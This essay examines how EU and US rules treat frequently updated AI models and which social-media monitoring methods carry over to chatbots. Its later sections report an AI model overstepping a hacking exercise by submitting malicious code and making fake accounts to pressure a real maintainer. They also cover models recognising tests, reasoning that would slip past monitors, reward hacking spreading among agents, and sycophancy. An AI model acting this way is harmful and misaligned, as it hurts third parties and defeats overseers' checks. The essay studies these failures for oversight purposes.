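The European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use it to search the web each month. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so nobody yet knows how well they will work.

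Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate search from chat, and that it is not yet clear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" that the DSA requires a service's risk assessment to cover. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT affects the mental health of people who confide in it. Otherwise the assessment could focus on how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

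The designation gives researchers the same rights to request data that they have for feeds. But the duty to describe the main ranking parameters is written for online platforms, so it may not apply to ChatGPT.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the limits of the rule on assessments before launch. The rule would have required an assessment only if OpenAI considered the update a new functionality likely to have a critical impact. A company with the same favourable test results could decide in good faith that it had nothing to assess.

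### One model over its life

Another EU law, the AI Act, applies to language models whether or not they search the web. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run, including further training after release. A new checkpoint is therefore not legally a new model, but the provider must keep the model's technical documentation up to date.

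Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to extra training and does not address many changes to the software around a model.

A new system prompt uses no training compute, so it could never reach the threshold of a third of the original training compute, however much it changed the answers. If a new checkpoint came out every five hours and each update used 0.01% of the original compute, reaching the threshold would take about 3,333 updates, or nearly two years. Even then, the updates would count as a change only if regulators added them together.

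The test in the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice is based on risk instead. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update it if that justification has been "materially undermined". More training, new tools and longer reasoning can all be reasons for an update. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

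This test can cover a change to a system prompt, such as one that removes a safeguard against helping with biological weapons. But it concerns only the most severe risks. The Code focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so the prompt change that made Grok talk about "white genocide" would probably not have triggered the test.

A company that updates its model every five hours has a strong reason to decide that no single checkpoint undermines its report, because otherwise it would have to stop releasing updates until it had reassessed the model. But 800 checkpoints together might undermine the report even if none does alone. The six-monthly update to the report limits how long such a drift can go unreported, though only for the company's most capable models.

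### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to report.

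This makes the criteria public, so outsiders can hold a company to them. But two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. A new system prompt probably does not create a modified version of the model, since the parameters stay the same. A developer could compare each of its five-hour checkpoints with the one before, and might then never report any, or it could compare each with the last version it reported on.

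The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. A yearly review would eventually cover every change, including a run of small ones, but it could come long after a change had caused harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

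| Rule | What triggers it | New system prompt | New checkpoint every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act guidelines | Another company's modification uses over a third of the original compute | Never | Not for any one checkpoint |
| Code of Practice | The safety justification is "materially undermined" | Only if it affects a severe risk | Rarely for any one checkpoint |
| SB 53 | "A substantially modified version" | Probably not | Depends on the developer's criteria |

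### A proposal for three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger applies when a model's score on a set of benchmarks changes by more than a fixed amount, when the model refuses noticeably more or fewer requests in a standard safety test, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the model.

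A drift trigger applies when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ too much from its earlier answers, even if its abilities have not changed. The provider must then update its documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a part of the system, such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the routing or the amount of computing the model may use per answer. The provider must then log the change within a set time.

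These rules would require a company to log every change to a system prompt, whatever its effect. They would also have required Anthropic to log the lower reasoning effort and the limit on message length, two of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in 2026. They would have helped less with Anthropic's routing faults of August 2025, because a company cannot log a change it doesn't know about.

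If a provider produces a checkpoint every five hours, whether it reaches a drift limit depends on which earlier version it compares each checkpoint with. Suppose the limit is 5 points on some scale and each checkpoint moves the answers by 0.1 points in the same direction. The provider will never reach the limit if it compares each checkpoint with the one before, but it will reach the limit after 50 checkpoints, or about ten days, if it compares each with the last documented version. A regulator that adopted the proposal would need to specify the second method.

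Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could optimise for the reference tests while their models drifted in ways the tests did not measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but expect this only to reduce the problem. A provider acting in good faith could also miss a fault. A drift test might have shown that GPT-4o's answers had changed in April 2025 without showing that they had become flattering.

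The component trigger is harder to game this way because it depends on what engineers did, not on a score. Its weakness is that the provider keeps the log. Outsiders could check the log against the cheap detection tests that Chauvin and colleagues developed. A large shift with no matching entry would be a reason to ask questions. Many providers' terms could discourage such checks, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

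## Which monitoring methods carry over to language models

An outsider with legal protection would still need a method that works on chatbots. Most methods developed for feeds have a counterpart for language models, and some work better there.

| Method | Easier with language models | Harder with language models | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | Two models can answer the same message | Serious harms are too rare for small tests to detect | OpenAI, Cursor |
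| Holdout groups | An old snapshot stays exactly as it was | People in the group miss safety improvements | Unclear |
| Prevalence sampling | Software can read whole conversations | Conversations are private and each answer is new | OpenAI |
| Surveys | The same questions work for any model | People like flattery | OpenAI with MIT |
| Outside probes | Anyone can send the same prompt again | Models may recognise a test | Academics, UK government |
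| Change logs | Models and prompts can have version names | Agents can change each other's behaviour without an update | Most providers, often with little detail |

### Experiments on users

Tests on private chatbot conversations avoid much of the interference that distorts tests on feeds. A post Maria writes can appear in her cousin's feed, but a chatbot that flatters Maria doesn't change her cousin's chatbot. Interference can return if a company trains on users' reactions, as Cursor does, because one group's behaviour may then shape the model that another group gets.

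A company can also give an old and a new model the same message. Replaying a feed requires the posts and user data from that day, but replaying a language model's answer often requires only the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared answers from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Replays can compare single answers but can't show how a long conversation would have gone, because a user's next message depends on the model's last answer.

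Live tests need many users to detect a rare harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, an A/B test would need about 112,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 50% rise, based on the sample-size formula for prevalence. To detect a 5% rise, it would need about 9.2 million in each group, even if the software recognised every case correctly. A 5% rise among 800 million weekly users would affect 28,000 more people.

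*Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post that compares experiments at Meta and OpenAI, argues that both companies could probably measure effects on vulnerable groups very precisely, but only if they tested enough people and looked for the harm. OpenAI said that its A/B tests before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users involved a small number of users and lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

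A holdout group would be less contaminated on a chatbot than it was on Twitter, where people in the holdout still saw what users of the ranked feed had shared. A provider could keep 1% of users on a fixed snapshot for a year, then compare their loneliness with everyone else's. But the provider would have to pay to keep the old model running, and it would be withholding better answers from people who might be suicidal. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions no holdout group, though the company may have one.

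### Counting conversations that show distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. For suicide, the message figure includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones. Platformer calculated in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that 0.15% of users meant 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's figures count people as well as messages, whereas Meta's prevalence figures leave out the number of people.

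OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, asked outside clinicians to review them and used them to identify conversations that showed signs of distress. It accepted some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. Because these signs are so rare, false positives can make up most of the flagged cases. OpenAI's post gives no error rate, but if the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.05%.

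The system can also miss cases because signs of risk may be subtle and spread over many messages, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that the company might be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They cited studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes who might be vulnerable, so it does not contradict an estimate of how many people show signs of psychosis in one week.

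The estimates also measure how many users show signs of distress, not how ChatGPT responds to them, so a flattering model and a careful one could have the same figures. The rate of bad answers is closer to Facebook's prevalence measure, but for live conversations OpenAI published only how much that rate had fallen. It estimated a 65% fall since August for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, which could mean a fall from 40% of answers to 14%, or from 4% to 1.4%.

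The size of the improvement depended on how OpenAI measured it. On a set of deliberately hard mental health conversations, the share of answers that failed an automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. Clinicians found a cut of only 39%, though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores may partly reflect how well the model had learned to meet the test's criteria. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of answers, so their judgements have limits too.

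Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, former officials at US consumer protection agencies, criticised the estimates in a commentary for Georgetown Law (2025). They objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, or committed to regular updates. OpenAI had itself warned that future figures might not be comparable.

Platformer hoped for new figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, had none. A STAT article excerpted in April in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) still relied on the October estimates.

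Outsiders can't fill the gap by sampling conversations, because almost everything that happens with a chatbot is private, as in Instagram's direct messages. Labelling also takes more work per view, because a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, while a reviewer's judgement of a Facebook post holds for everyone who saw it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for borrowing transparency reports from social media. They listed basic questions about harm from chatbots that nobody outside the companies could answer. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* proposes that companies report to state officials how often their systems detect a crisis and how often they get it wrong. Those error rates would let readers judge how much of the 0.07% was real.

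### Asking users about their experiences

Surveys carry over with the least change, because a question about what happened last week doesn't depend on which model the person used. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its 2024 study with MIT.

The wording of a survey matters more for chatbots than for feeds. Stanford researchers asked more than 1,000 volunteers to discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had modified to remove the tendency to agree. Platformer reports that people who received flattering answers rated them more highly and trusted the chatbot more. They also felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. The flattering chatbot would therefore have scored better in a satisfaction survey. Questions about quarrels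 with friends, similar to Instagram's questions on bad experiences, might have revealed the harm. Surveys could still miss people who have lost touch with reality, because they may not report it.

### Models that recognise a test

Moving from feeds to language models helps outside probes the most, because sending a prompt takes far less work than auditing a feed. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) call for continuous monitoring so that the public can understand how AI affects politics.

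A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A social media platform can detect and ban an auditor's bots, but its ranking model does not reason about why an account is watching particular videos.

Evidence that this matters comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

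In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on that kind of attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for three newer Claude models: 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had made the newer models safer or whether they had become better at recognising the test.

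A model can also behave worse because it treats a situation as unreal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its output described the results of its actions as fabricated. It might have acted more carefully on the real internet. Either way, a score from the simulation may be a poor guide to the model's behavior for customers.

Asking the model what it would do is an unreliable alternative. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the notes that Mythos 5 would use to continue its task, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run when it resumed the task. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

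Language models can give monitors a written record of their reasoning, which no feed provides. This record helped the researchers understand the incident, but the reasoning often contained bad excuses. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

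### Agents that copy each other

Many companies now run AI agents in teams, where each agent can read the others' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

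Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

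Neighbours working on the same problem might cheat for the same reason, so the gap between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that agents copied each other. But Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what each agent saw. When the record of teammates' work contained one cheat marked as accepted, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%.

This is the same kind of interference that distorts experiments on feeds. In the formula from those experiments, a test of a single agent measures the agent's own tendency (*a*) but misses the effect of many agents seeing each other's work (*b*). The parameters of Vaid's models never changed while cheating nearly tripled, so a test designed to detect a new model would have found nothing.

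The remedy is similar too, and it is easier to apply to agents than to people. Weixin had to divide its viewers and creators into separate markets to measure the full effect of a new algorithm. A laboratory can create as many separate networks of agents as it can afford, then run some on the old model and some on the new one.

Vaid's results may not hold for ordinary work. Every problem had a faulty test, so no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

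Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which redefined symbols so that the checker accepted a false proof. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. In another incident, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced them less than it seems.

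### Change logs and stored transcripts

A change log would not record cheating that spreads among agents, because no engineer makes a change. It can still help with updates to the model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the October update for users in distress, appeared 24 days after that update.

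Stored transcripts can reveal problems that nobody logged. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

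Facebook's logs can show who saw a post, but not whether it made them angrier. A transcript of an agent's work records the harmful act itself, so a company can search for it months later. However, Anthropic was searching transcripts from its own tests, training and other internal work, and searching customers' conversations raises the privacy problem again.

### The hopeful reading of the precedent

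Writers who compare chatbots with social media usually do so as a warning. In March 2025, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* asked whether AI companies would learn from social networks' mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let's Learn from Social Media Mistakes* argues that chatbots would do deeper damage if they followed the same path, because they simulate care and attention. But the history of feeds can also support a hopeful argument:

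1. Billions of people have used feeds that companies change all the time.
2. People noticed when the feeds caused harm.
3. Companies then fixed the problems.
4. Language models are similar enough that the same will happen with them.

People noticed many harms from social media feeds, but the known cases cannot show what share of harms people catch, because unnoticed harms are not in the record. Nobody outside YouTube can now test whether its recommendations drew people towards extremism in 2017.

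Companies only partly fixed the problems. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero, but not until 32 months after it launched its 2018 formula. YouTube cut recommendations of conspiracy videos in 2019, but those recommendations were rising again within months.

OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, which is the best evidence that problems with language models could be handled better than problems with social media feeds. But OpenAI still took months to address mental health crises among users.

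### The critical reading

A critic can draw a different argument from the same history:

1. People inside the company notice a harm first.
2. The company delays a fix that would reduce engagement.
3. The public finds out through leaks and lawsuits.
4. AI companies have similar incentives, so they will act in the same way.

Facebook's 2018 change fits the first three claims well, from the internal surveys that revealed the problem to the leak that made it public.

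Insiders have not always been the first to notice problems with language models. Users complained about Claude's faults before Anthropic found the causes, though OpenAI's specialists had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its launch.

The evidence on whether companies put engagement first is mixed. OpenAI launched the update because test users liked it, then withdrew it despite those results, and later made GPT-5 less flattering. *Turning a big dial* takes the withdrawal as evidence that companies don't always put engagement first, because they also worry about reputation and lawsuits. But it warns that a company that can increase engagement will always be tempted to. OpenAI's later goal of increasing daily users by 5% supports this warning.

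AI companies have also been more open about faults than Facebook was. OpenAI published its estimates of distress, and Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with Claude. But the public knows about OpenAI's internal argument over the GPT-4o update, and about the 5% goal, mainly because employees talked to reporters. Companies seem more willing to disclose a technical fault than a decision to accept a risk for growth.

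The critical argument is therefore strongest for harms that come from something users like, because fixing them costs the company money. It is weaker for faults such as Anthropic's routing errors, which annoyed customers and benefited nobody.

### Slow harms and sudden ones

Both arguments draw on harms that build up slowly. If a feed makes people a little angrier every month, fixing it after two years still prevents the harm it would have done in the third. But an agent that attacks someone's software can finish before anyone has reviewed its work. UK AISI's security team noticed the July 2026 incident because of unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The attempt had already reached real people, though AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

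The long record of social media feeds is no evidence that such attacks will be rare, because a recommender system can't carry one out. It can choose which posts to show, but it can't write malicious code or open fake accounts.

Sampling also gives weak protection against rare and severe events. If a company checks 10,000 randomly chosen agent runs and finds no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. With a million runs a day, that would be about 300 attacks daily. If a harm at the same rate developed slowly, the company would have time to collect a larger sample.

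The history of feeds is more informative about how companies decide. Facebook had years to act on its researchers' warnings, so lack of time does not explain its delay. A company that hesitates over a slow harm might act faster in an emergency, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but even a three-day response would be too late for an attack that takes an hour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent a model from causing harm whether or not it behaves as expected. For an agent that can do serious damage in one run, this means restricting its access before the run starts.
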